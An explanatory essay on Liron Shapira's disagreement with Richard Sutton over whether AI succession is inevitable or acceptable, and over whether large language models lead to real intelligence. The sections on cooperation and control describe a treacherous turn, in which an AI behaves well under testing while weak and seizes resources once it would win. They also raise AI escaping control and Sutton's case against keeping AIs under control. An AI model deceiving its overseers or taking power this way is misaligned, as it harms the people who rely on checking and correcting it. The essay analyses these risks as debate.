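# Liron Shapira's response to Richard Sutton on AI succession and large language models

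## The interview, the reaction and the two men

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the wrong place to start if the goal is real intelligence. He also said that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it now is, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, rejects both claims. He gives about even odds that AI ends in catastrophe, and he wants governments to halt the development that Sutton considers unstoppable.

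The two claims are consistent. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton wrote that the AI of the future will learn from experience and be much more powerful for it, and that this AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. His doubts about language models concern which kind of AI will become that powerful, so they are no reason to expect less of AI in the long run. They do affect the timing, which matters a great deal to Shapira, who expects superhuman AI soon. If today's systems don't lead to superhuman AI, the danger he fears is probably further off.

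### Four terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to get more reward. A puppy that gets a biscuit whenever it sits soon sits more often, and nobody has to show it a correct example first. The reward can be anything. Sutton's examples are winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous stock of human writing. A phone's keyboard does this on a very small scale when it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you", because people have often written that. Developers then usually train the LLM further, often with reinforcement learning.

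Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Employers face a smaller version of this problem. A salesman paid commission on every signed contract may sign up customers who are sure to cancel within a month, which earns him money but does nothing for the firm. The firm can find out and sack him, but people who worry about alignment fear that nobody could catch and stop a system much cleverer than its makers.

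AI succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans go extinct. Sutton uses the term a little more broadly, to include a handover to augmented humans, people whose abilities technology has extended. Many people who would dread rule by machines might mind that much less.

### Richard Sutton

Sutton made his name with temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for coping with rewards that arrive late. A chess player finds out only at the end whether the forty moves before were any good. In TD learning the system keeps a running estimate of how things will turn out, called a value function, and learns from the changes in that estimate. Sutton explained it to Patel with the capture of a piece: the estimated chance of winning goes up, and the rise at once reinforces the move that led to the capture, long before the game is over. The textbook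 form of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation s, r is the reward that has just arrived, and s′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones, and α sets how big a correction the system makes. The expression in square brackets measures surprise, the gap between the system's earlier estimate and the one it now has reason to make. If the gap is zero, the system makes no correction. Much of Sutton's complaint about language models is that, once in use, they are never surprised in this sense and so do not adjust, whatever happens.

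Patel also credits Sutton with policy-gradient methods. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. These methods adjust it in small steps, making actions that brought more reward than usual more likely and the others less likely. Developers now train language models with descendants of the technique. In *AI's architect*, a profile for the University of Alberta, MacPherson (2025) lists better reasoning in chatbots among the uses of RL. Sutton has therefore supplied some of the tools for the systems he criticises. His quarrel is with the underlying models to which developers apply RL, and he can hardly object that the systems contain no RL.

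Sutton likes to connect his early work to the famous game-playing programs. Gerald Tesauro used TD learning to build TD-Gammon, which played backgammon at the level of the best humans. Sutton regards AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the leading Go players, as in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a new kind of search. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have in the end beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people who build ever larger language models cite the essay in support of their approach.

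The Association for Computing Machinery gave Sutton and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning. The award is the highest prize in computing and comes with US$1 million. It was announced in March 2025, when the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, published *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). According to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he led DeepMind's laboratory in Edmonton until its parent company, Alphabet, closed it in 2023, and he then worked as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company.

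Sutton does not seem troubled by disagreeing with his field. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton* quotes him as saying in 2023 that he had "always been somewhat out of favour" and that contrarians often turn out right. He told Patel that he is content to be out of step for decades at a time, though he now prefers to call himself a classicist, someone who sides with what thinkers about the mind have long believed rather than with current fashion.

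Sutton disagrees about the dangers of AI with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award before him and have both signed public warnings. He dislikes the term "AI safety", and he told BetaKit that the "doomers" are out of line and that what he fears most is AI becoming a scapegoat for the world's problems. He went further in a keynote speech in Shanghai on 11 September 2025, fifteen days before the Patel interview came out. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports him as saying that certain organisations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it. In his talk abstract, he calls for decentralised cooperation instead of centralised control based on fear. His Turing Award is a good reason to take his judgement of learning methods seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of who should run the future, because other winners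 flatly disagree with him about that.

### Liron Shapira

Shapira is not an AI researcher. NonZero (2025), the writer Robert Wright's newsletter, introduces him through his ties to Relationship Hero, a relationship-coaching company, and Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. His main work on AI is his show, whose mission, according to Doom Debates (2025), is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to build "social infrastructure for high-quality debate". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

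The show has two main formats. In the debates, Shapira argues with a guest, often one who strongly disagrees with him. Guests that February and March included the economist Noah Smith and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who expects AI to take people's jobs but not to kill people (Shapira, 2026). In the episodes he calls "Liron Reacts", he plays a recording of somebody else's talk or interview and pauses it to argue with what was said. The second format suits listeners who want each weak step in an argument challenged as it comes up, but the person on the recording, in this case Sutton, cannot correct a misunderstanding or reply.

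People in these circles ask one another for a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira's is about 50%. He gave that figure in *Who was Liron Shapira before Doom*, an interview of December 2023, and again in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, an interview of 2026. In between, in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, an episode of July 2025, he gave the same odds that civilisation ends by 2040, which is a slightly bolder claim because it has a deadline. Since the number has not changed through two and a half years of rapid progress in AI, it is probably best read as "about as likely as not" rather than as the output of a calculation. Estimates differ enormously even among people who have thought hard about the question. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shapira debated for two hours, puts his own below 1%.

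Most of the reasoning behind the 50% comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for about two decades that a superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the web forum where many of these arguments developed, and Shapira's 2023 interview has a chapter on how it changed his life. Shapira's conversation with Wright on 15 October 2025 opens with why he became a "Yudkowskian". In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, he called his position similar to Yudkowsky's. They probably agree more on the argument than on the number, since Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

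The clearest short statement of the case comes from Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, a series of debates with members of the audience at a conference in Berkeley that June. It has three parts:

1. "Godlike" artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond the human level, is coming soon.
2. Its makers will fail to align the first such systems.
3. Even if they succeed, the equilibrium that follows will be lethal.

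Sutton and Shapira both expect superintelligence, and both expect the most intelligent things to end up with the resources and the power. They disagree about whether anyone can prevent that and whether anyone should want to.

### The interview of September 2025

Web Directions' *Richard Sutton* dates the interview to 26 September 2025 and gives its length as an hour and six minutes. It took place in Edmonton, in a studio that Amii lent. Patel's published timestamps divide the interview as follows.

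| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Are LLMs a dead end? | 0:00 | 13:04 |
| Do humans do imitation learning? | 13:04 | 10:06 |
| The Era of Experience | 23:10 | 10:29 |
| Current architectures generalize poorly | 33:39 | 7:50 |
| Surprises in the AI field | 41:29 | 5:12 |
| Will The Bitter Lesson still apply after AGI? | 46:41 | 7:07 |
| Succession to AI | 53:48 | 12:34 |

The first four chapters, which take up more than 41 of the 66 minutes, are one long argument about how minds learn and whether language models learn that way. Only the last twelve and a half minutes cover succession, so Sutton had rather little time to defend his most startling claim.

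Patel resisted Sutton more on language models than on succession. He pushed back on language models for most of an hour, and Sutton at one point asked him not to be difficult. On succession, Patel said he agreed with every step of Sutton's brief argument that it was inevitable, then pressed him on whether the outcome would be good and how people might steer it. Neither Patel nor Sutton argued that humanity could decline to build its successor, which is where Shapira's disagreement starts.

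The phrase "dead end" appears in the full title, "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end", and in Patel's introduction, but Sutton does not use it in the conversation itself. He says that language models start in the wrong place and that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. He also calls their skill with language surprising and impressive. His remarks are compatible with a milder reading, in which language models are useful, even very useful, but are later replaced by a better method.

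### Shapira's reactions to Sutton

Shapira had already challenged Sutton a year earlier, in August 2024, when he published a reaction to Sutton's interview with Daniel Faggella about AI succession. Faggella is a podcaster who asks AI researchers what should come after humanity.

His response to the Patel interview is much harder to find. The audio feed of *Doom Debates* lists no episode named for it between September and December 2025. The show's crossover episode of 2 October 2025 with the AI news hosts Wes Roth and Dylan Curious covers Shapira's proposal for an international treaty, but its chapter list does not mention Sutton. Shapira also co-hosts a weekly programme with John Sherman and Michael, of the channel Lethal Intelligence. None of the eight episode descriptions that Warning Shots (2025) published from 7 September to 26 October mentions Sutton, although the hosts spent part of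 the 12 October episode on the startup Mechanize and its declaration that the automation of every job is "inevitable". Shapira may have responded to the interview in a separate video or during another episode, but these listings contain no record of it.

Shapira's objections to Sutton by name therefore come from August 2024, and his wider case comes from the other interviews and debates, especially the one in Berkeley in June 2026. In the 2024 episode, Shapira was responding to what Sutton told Faggella, so his objections apply to the Patel interview only where Sutton repeated those arguments.

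## Whether AI succession can be prevented

Sutton thinks that nobody can prevent it. He gave Patel an argument in four steps, the same four he had presented in his Shanghai speech two weeks earlier:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will go on to reach superintelligence.
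4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad.

The words "or augmented humans" make Sutton's conclusion much easier to defend. If governments permanently banned superhuman machines and people used implants or gene editing to become far cleverer than anyone alive now, his conclusion would be true even though AI had taken over nothing. Shapira campaigns against the machines, so he could get everything he wants without proving Sutton wrong. He has to resist the narrower claim that AI systems will end up in charge. The four steps support that claim less well because they leave open whether machines or enhanced people will be the most intelligent.

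### "Likely" and "inevitable"

The remark about world government describes the present, but the other three steps are forecasts, and Sutton is vague about when they will come true. In July 2026 he said that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He told journalists the same day that the industry's median estimate was 2040, but that AGI could arrive ten years earlier or twenty years later (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). So his description of today's politics has to stay true until some time between 2030 and 2060, which is a strong assumption.

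The lack of a world government also doesn't prove that countries can't agree to prevent superintelligence. Countries can agree on one issue even if they disagree on almost everything else. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without first agreeing on how to run the world. A binding agreement not to build superintelligence would make Sutton's claim about disunity false on the one subject that matters here. If countries kept to the agreement, his claim that researchers will go past the human level would also be false, since the only reason he gives for it is that nobody can stop them.

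Suppose each of the three forecasts has a 90% chance of coming true, given the ones before it, which is a generous estimate. The chance that all three come true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That is high enough to be worrying, but it does not make succession inevitable. An inevitable outcome is also more than a very probable one, because it will happen whatever people do. A house with a leaking roof will very probably rot if nobody repairs it, but the rot is not inevitable while the owner can still have the roof fixed. Sutton's argument supports the claim that succession is likely if nobody acts, and Shapira would readily agree with that.

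Sutton himself seems to have accepted something close to this. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel at which Sutton discussed these ideas with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. According to Rifat, the panellists agreed, among other things, that unforeseen downturns interrupt technological progress and that individual decisions can matter.

The best defence of the word "inevitable" is that the argument sets no deadline for succession. A ban has to hold every year, because it fails if anyone builds superintelligence even once. If a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Countries also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

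Enforcement would probably get harder, too. Sutton's long-term goal, which an interviewer put to him in the conversation that 金 published, is a model with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb uses. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, but they won't find a machine that uses so little. Shapira can't easily call this goal fanciful, because in Berkeley in June 2026 he cited the brain's 20 watts as evidence that a shortage of power won't hold superintelligence back for long.

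This is a good argument against a permanent ban that relies on counting computer chips, but a weaker one against a pause, because even a temporary pause would be worth having. If researchers spent fifty years learning how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one, whatever followed would be very different from what Shapira fears.

### The case for a pause

In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a discussion from March 2026, Shapira argues for stopping AI development before anything has gone badly wrong, because people will get no second try. Engineers normally make a technology safe by building bad versions and fixing them. A superintelligence that escaped control would end that process, because people could no longer switch it off and adjust it. He compares the situation to a first rocket launch by people who know a little about fuel and steering, in which the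 rocket explodes by default.

Whether to stop AI development now depends on whether that is right. If early failures are small and people can recover from them, ordinary regulation may be enough, and stopping now would give up large benefits for little gain in safety. But if people can't recover from the first serious failure, a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late. Sutton doesn't address in his four steps whether people could recover.

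Shapira defends a treaty backed by force. In April 2026 he debated Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shapira answered the charge that this was a call for violence by arguing that the proposal has the same structure as any other proposal for international law, in which states agree on a rule and back it with force. The comparison is partly fair, but ordinary treaties bind only the countries that sign them. A ban on superintelligence would be of little use if countries could avoid it by not signing, and bombing a country that never agreed to the ban is a much more radical idea.

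The Doom Debates notes for an episode that same month invite applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which Shapira helps choose grants. The fund might support milder measures, including certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, committees with a veto over large deployments, and global off switches. Most of these could begin in one country.

At the March discussion a participant gave the usual objection, that "we" will not slow down because the Chinese won't. This holds if the winner of the race gets to use the superintelligence, since each country then gains by cheating on an agreement to slow down. If Shapira is right that nobody can control it, a country that cheats destroys itself along with everyone else. Staying out is then in its own interest, provided that it trusts the others to stay out. A treaty's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether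 governments believe in the danger. Sutton holds that succession can't be prevented, but he also tells audiences that the fear is exaggerated, and so argues against the belief most likely to make prevention possible.

People disagree about the odds of such agreements. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Rodriguez interviewed in September 2025, gave a roughly 25–30% chance that countries will coordinate and use checks on computer hardware to enforce their agreements. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, considers American–Chinese deals to slow the most advanced AI dead but thinks deals to restrict its misuse are feasible. Shapira isn't hopeful either. When a debater in Berkeley suggested that warnings like his would bring people to their senses, Shapira answered that "humanity is generally insane". His forecast about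 coordination is therefore fairly close to Sutton's. But he treats the failure to coordinate as a mistake that people can still correct, and even Kokotajlo's modest odds, if roughly right, are far too high to justify the word "inevitable".

Calling an outcome inevitable can also help bring it about. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company, one of the people building superintelligence, as saying that "we cannot stop at this point". In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, responds to the complaint that such talk robs citizens of their agency. He says that people who want to change history need a realistic picture of what they can change, or they will waste effort on things the structure of the situation prevents them from changing. He is right, but that is a reason to find out how hard a treaty would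 be rather than to assume the answer.

### Cooperation and control

Sutton also thinks people would be wrong to keep AI under strict control, even if they could. At the 2023 panel, as Rifat reports, he asked who should have the authority to set an AI's goals, and he called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. He argued that free AI agents could live with people much as people with very different goals live with each other. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which he thinks should stay tools. In Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government, he called decentralised cooperation sturdier than a common purpose. He told Patel that people who insist on one global future will end up in conflict with those who want another.

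The danger of concentrated control is the strongest part of Sutton's case. An authority able to stop superintelligence everywhere would need the power to inspect every large computer on Earth and shut it down. Whoever ran that authority could quietly license their own project. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the problem, because a perfectly obedient AI would obey whoever controlled it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and robot soldiers would remove that risk. Kokotajlo, who is not on Sutton's side, also warns that in a world with only a handful of superintelligent systems, those few would control the armies and the information people see. The fund that might pay for global off switches also has a separate set of grants for avoiding concentrations of authority.

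A treaty need not create a world ruler. States that promise one another to hold back, and check that the others do, are cooperating without a central authority, as Sutton recommends. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, but it is hard to see how a change can be voluntary if it will happen whatever anyone wants.

Spreading the technology widely has its own dangers. At the March 2026 discussion, Shapira assumed for the sake of argument that every AI faithfully serves its owner. Everyone, including terrorists, would then have a genie that can carry out a billion operations at once. Decentralisation works well among people partly because one person can do only limited damage.

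*Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (Shapira, 2024) devotes several chapters to decentralisation and cooperation before discussing the treacherous turn, a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. The scenario rests on a simple objection to Sutton, that cooperation lasts only while each side needs the other. Humans cooperate very well with one another, but this did not help tigers, which had nothing to offer in return and which humans now keep in zoos.

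### When taking beats trading

Suppose an AI and humanity share a world with 100 units of resources. If they trade peacefully, the AI gets 60. If the AI tries to take everything, the fight destroys 10 units and the winner keeps the other 90. If the AI loses, people switch it off and it gets nothing. If its chance of winning is *p*, it gets 90*p* units on average by fighting, so an AI that cares only about resources does better by fighting than by trading when *p* is above two-thirds.

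| AI's chance of winning | Average gain from taking | Gain from trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 60 | Trade |
| 50% | 45 | 60 | Trade |
| 90% | 81 | 60 | Take |

The AI's goal is the same in every row. It keeps its promises when its chance of winning is 10% and still keeps them at 50%, so observers see a long record of good behaviour that grows more reassuring every year. When its chances improve a little more, it attacks. The record was accurate, but it only showed how the AI behaves when it would probably lose. An AI that expected to grow stronger might wait past the two-thirds mark to improve its chances further. Shapira compares AI testing to an exam that a student passes by cheating, because the system looks aligned to its examiners but does something else once it is free.

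The AI would not turn from trade to takeover if it cared enough about people. Suppose it counts the harm of a takeover as a loss of 40 units whenever it wins. Victory is then worth only 50 units to it, less than the 60 it gets from trade, so it keeps trading even when it is certain to win. Alignment therefore matters much more than a balance of power, which prevents a takeover only until the balance changes.

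In Berkeley, a debater called Ishan challenged the assumption about goals. He said that a new neural network has no wish to kill anyone, and asked why training should produce an AI that doesn't care about people and hides it. Shapira replied that the world tends towards intelligent programs that copy themselves and seize resources, as it once tended towards biological life. This is an analogy, and Ishan was right to ask for evidence. Shapira made a better argument when he said that most systems may well be friendly, but if millions of them run with nobody in charge, a single one that spreads like a computer virus could be enough. Sutton's preference for decentralisation makes that harder to rule out.

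Other AIs might deter theft. In Doom Debates' *AI Doom Debate* (2024), Kelvin Santos argued that AIs will use the same systems of money and ownership as people, and will therefore uphold property rights even if their values drift away from ours. In the example, if the other AIs punished a thief so heavily that victory was worth only 50, no AI would steal, however strong it was. This is probably the best mechanism for the peaceful coexistence Sutton hopes for, but it works only if the AIs recognize humans' property rights. In the nineteenth century, the European powers mostly respected one another's claims in Africa but ignored those of the people who lived there.

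## Whether AI succession would be acceptable

Even if nobody can prevent AI succession, it might still be a disaster. In about five billion years the Sun will probably swallow the Earth, and the fact that nobody can prevent this is no reason to be proud of it. Sutton tends to treat whether succession is inevitable and whether it would be good as one question. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, he wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step for the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Courage makes sense in the face of anything inevitable, but pride makes sense only if the outcome is good, so Sutton needs separate reasons to think succession would be good.

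He has also wavered on how good the outcome will be. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that it would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Three months later he told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are bad, which is a much easier position to defend.

### Sutton's reasons for pride

Sutton told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and think better, so finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. This is a good reason to be pleased with the discovery, but not necessarily with its consequences. Splitting the atom was also a great discovery, and many physicists dreaded what governments would do with it.

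Sutton's grander reason concerns what he calls the age of design, an idea he explained to Patel and named in the title of *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), his first large public talk after winning the Turing Award. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Two parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Engineers understand the machines they design and can change them at will. AI would be the first designed intelligence, and it could design further AIs. Sutton ranks this among the four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings.

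Others had similar ideas before Sutton. In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, a theological critique, Dorobantu (2021) attributes to the futurists Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock the view that humanity fulfils its cosmic destiny by inventing AI. He calls this the "midwife proposal".

AI developers don't understand their systems the way engineers understand a bridge. They design a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody fully understands. By Sutton's own test, the result is more like a child than a bridge. The agents he hopes for may be even harder to understand, since they would keep changing after leaving the laboratory. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, predict agents that become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. Crouse reports in *Is 'The Era of Experience'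 Upon Us?* that both men accept that such systems could be hard to interpret and that people might have fewer chances to step in.

Digital minds would also be very good at replicating. Sutton told Patel that an AI could learn about the world once and then serve as the starting point for endless copies, which he considers far more efficient than raising every child from scratch. Even if design did replace replication, a later stage of the universe is not necessarily better, just as a star is not necessarily better for having burned out.

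Sutton's last reason is that people can choose how to feel. They can call AIs their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or call them alien and be horrified. He admitted to Patel that it is odd to call such a strong feeling a choice. The bigger problem is that the choice doesn't affect how the AIs behave. If a couple decides to treat a troubled teenager as their son, they change what they owe him, but they don't learn whether he is violent.

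At the 2023 panel that Rifat describes, Sutton added that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. If the AIs have feelings, he is surely right. But choosing not to build them would not enslave anyone, and a duty to free them would not require us to put them in charge.

### Patel's challenges

Patel was willing to count AIs as part of humanity but didn't find that very reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have no control over atom bombs or nation states anyway. He added that people who think the world is in good shape fear change more than those who, like him, think it is "pretty bad".

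Neither answer works. Someone with no say over atom bombs still cares a great deal whether one lands on their city. And a bad situation is a reason to want improvement, not just any change. Patel illustrated this second point with Russia in the 1900s. A Russian who was fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer before supporting it, and some who didn't ask ended up under Bolshevik rule.

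Sutton then warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have their way because they got here first. He thinks people should work towards their own local goals, such as looking after their families, and that it is rather aggressive to insist on how the whole future must go. This is a fair criticism of people who want to plan the distant future in detail. But wanting one's children to survive is a local goal too, and a hostile successor would thwart it.

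Patel's best challenge compared AI development to raising children. He argued that sensible parents don't plan for their daughter to run Intel, but they do try to give her good values in case she does. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel said there aren't, but that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse requests to do harm, and that AI developers could aim for the same. Sutton restated this as teaching general principles, added that change should be voluntary, and said "That's all good."

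This is a significant concession, because teaching an AI to be honest and to refuse harmful requests is a modest form of alignment. If Sutton accepts that goal, much of his disagreement with Shapira is about whether anybody knows how to achieve it. In Singapore, however, he said people should change the world in which AIs live "instead of changing the AI", so that an AI sees cooperation as the natural thing to do, according to NUS News. But an AI that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so is the kind that makes a treacherous turn.

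Earlier in the interview, Sutton had described a danger that is in tension with his optimism. A digital mind that absorbs what one of its copies has learned might also absorb viruses or "hidden goals" that could warp or destroy it. So he thinks superintelligent minds will have good reason to distrust one another's goals. Humans would be much weaker than any of these minds, and would have at least as much reason to distrust their goals.

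### Worthy and worthless successors

Shapira could accept a future of "uploaded" humans, whose minds run on computers, or of other digital descendants who share none of his genes. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, he calls himself a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The usual term for an AI whose existence would be valuable enough to justify replacing humanity is a "worthy successor". Daniel Faggella popularised the term, and in 2024 Shapira critiqued Faggella's interview with Sutton. Faggella also organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson objected there that AI could simply remain a tool for human flourishing.

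Shapira objects that people who accept AI succession begin by saying that a successor could be worthy and end up endorsing whatever conquers everything, even if it has no more value than a cancer.

Changing humans is also very different from replacing them. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want to turn themselves into something posthuman from those who want to build new AIs that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres objects to both. Sutton's prediction covers both changing and replacing humans, so a listener who likes the idea of a better memory may seem to have agreed to human replacement too.

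Shapira's fear of a worthless successor rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Suppose somebody builds a program that is very good at achieving goals and tells it to make tiny paperclips. It studies metallurgy to make better paperclips and psychology to persuade people to give up their steel. As it becomes more intelligent, it uses every improvement to make paperclips. When a critic told Shapira that such a program would get bored, he answered that he hadn't programmed boredom into it. Eventually the program fills the universe with paperclips, which takes great intelligence but leaves nobody to enjoy a joke or a piece of music.

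Sutton's own work gives the thesis some support. The TD learning rule works the same way whether the reward counts chess wins or paperclips. When Patel asked what reward a general agent would have, Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary". He also likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open what the goals are. In this sense, a more intelligent successor is better at achieving its goals. Sutton would add a reward for understanding the world, but a successor can be curious about other creatures without being kind to them, as the history of animal experiments shows.

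The thesis is only about what is possible. To show that AI developers will produce something like the paperclip maker, Shapira needs his further claim that they will fail to align the first superintelligent systems. But the possibility is enough to refute anyone who would welcome every superintelligence simply because it is intelligent.

### The debate with lumpenspace

In May 2026 Shapira debated the writer known as lumpenspace, who comes close to that position. Lumpenspace is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI progress to go faster. He puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at about 30%, within perhaps two generations, and he is fine with that outcome. He puts the chance of a universe without anything of value close to zero. He agreed with Shapira that a universe of paperclips would be worthless, so they argued mostly about whether a superintelligence could want one.

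Lumpenspace says a highly intelligent AI couldn't pursue a single narrow goal, because goals grow richer as intelligence grows. An ant has more varied goals than a thermostat, a mouse more than an ant, and a person more than a mouse. People can also examine and change their own goals. Shapira countered with Jiro, the Tokyo chef who devotes his life to perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that nobody can imagine John von Neumann, one of the cleverest men of the last century, setting out to be the world's best at sudoku.

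The pattern is real, but evolution produced all the animals in it, so it may not hold for AIs. Similarly, someone who had studied only mammals might conclude that all intelligent animals have backbones, but octopuses don't. Lumpenspace's better evidence is current AIs, whose goals he said have become more varied as the systems have grown more intelligent. But developers train those systems on human writing, so the variety may come from people rather than from intelligence.

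Lumpenspace also argues that an AI that wants paperclips would lose to one that wants intelligence. Shapira replied that the paperclip AI would also want intelligence, as a means to making paperclips. He pictures an empire with clever sentinels on its borders, researchers working out how to fight the nearest aliens, and a vast interior of mindless copies. This seems right, because an AI that loves intelligence for its own sake has no obvious advantage in a war over one that acquires just as much of it in order to win.

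Lumpenspace's strongest argument is that self-improvement changes what a mind wants. Evolution selected people for having children, yet clever people use contraception. Shapira thinks an agent would improve itself to get what it already wants. For example, a man whose only wish was a billion-dollar mansion would turn himself into a better businessman than Jeff Bezos and still want the mansion. The contraception example is a problem for Shapira because it shows that a mind can drift away from the purpose of the process that made it. But the same kind of drift might lead an AI that began by caring about people to stop caring about them. Lumpenspace more or less accepts this, and said the future might look horrible to us and still contain value that we can't understand. Nobody could ever check that claim, so it is a poor reason to hand the world over to AI.

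Lumpenspace also argued that *Australopithecus*, our ape-like ancestor, would have been terrified by a modern city, and he is very glad that it had no way to align us. Shapira replied that morality can change without breaking down. He guessed that at least 20% of all the people who have ever lived would say we are doing pretty well if they heard a full description of modern life, including gay marriage. That is a weak claim, since up to 80% could still be appalled, and lumpenspace thinks most people would be.

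The people who are glad about the past are also its winners. When Patel raised the subject of future generations, Sutton asked whether he was thinking of the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. The Neanderthals were mostly not our ancestors but a separate branch of the family. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after our ancestors spread into their territory, and contributed around 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa. Blaise Agüera y Arcas said at the 2023 panel that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The Neanderthals may be one, though nobody knows how intelligent they were or how far our ancestors caused their extinction.

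### Are AIs like children?

Children share a lot with their parents before anyone teaches them anything. They feel pain, get lonely and become attached to the people who look after them. Upbringing builds on this. When a mother asks her son how he would like it if his sister hit him, the question works because he knows what being hit is like. Children are also weak for many years and grow up among adults who can restrain the dangerous ones.

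An AI that learns from human writing also inherits our languages, our jokes and our arguments about fairness, and it often behaves as a decent person in those texts would. This kinship is real but uncertain, because an AI could understand what people value without valuing it, as a good con man does with his victims.

Yet Sutton wants AI to have less of this inheritance. Crouse quotes him and Silver as foreseeing agents that get their motivation from "their experience of the environment" and not from "human judgement". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says that Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with his former student Javed, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". The chatbots he dismisses are therefore the nearest thing to offspring that humanity has made, and the systems he hopes will replace them would be much more like strangers.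 He could reply that an agent living among people would learn their ways from experience, as a foundling does, but a foundling already has a human brain.

Parents can often count on some gratitude as well. On his 24 April 2026 show, *Live Q&A*, Shapira told a caller, Will Lancer, that he thinks an AI will just follow whatever preferences it started with, though people naturally imagine it would know it owes its makers the chance to correct it. Lancer asked why an AI would stay attached to its morals if it found out that they were fake. In reply, Shapira recalled Christians at college who assumed that an atheist would stab people. His answer leaves some room for hope, because an AI that started out kind and kept its original preferences would stay kind even if it felt it owed its makers nothing.

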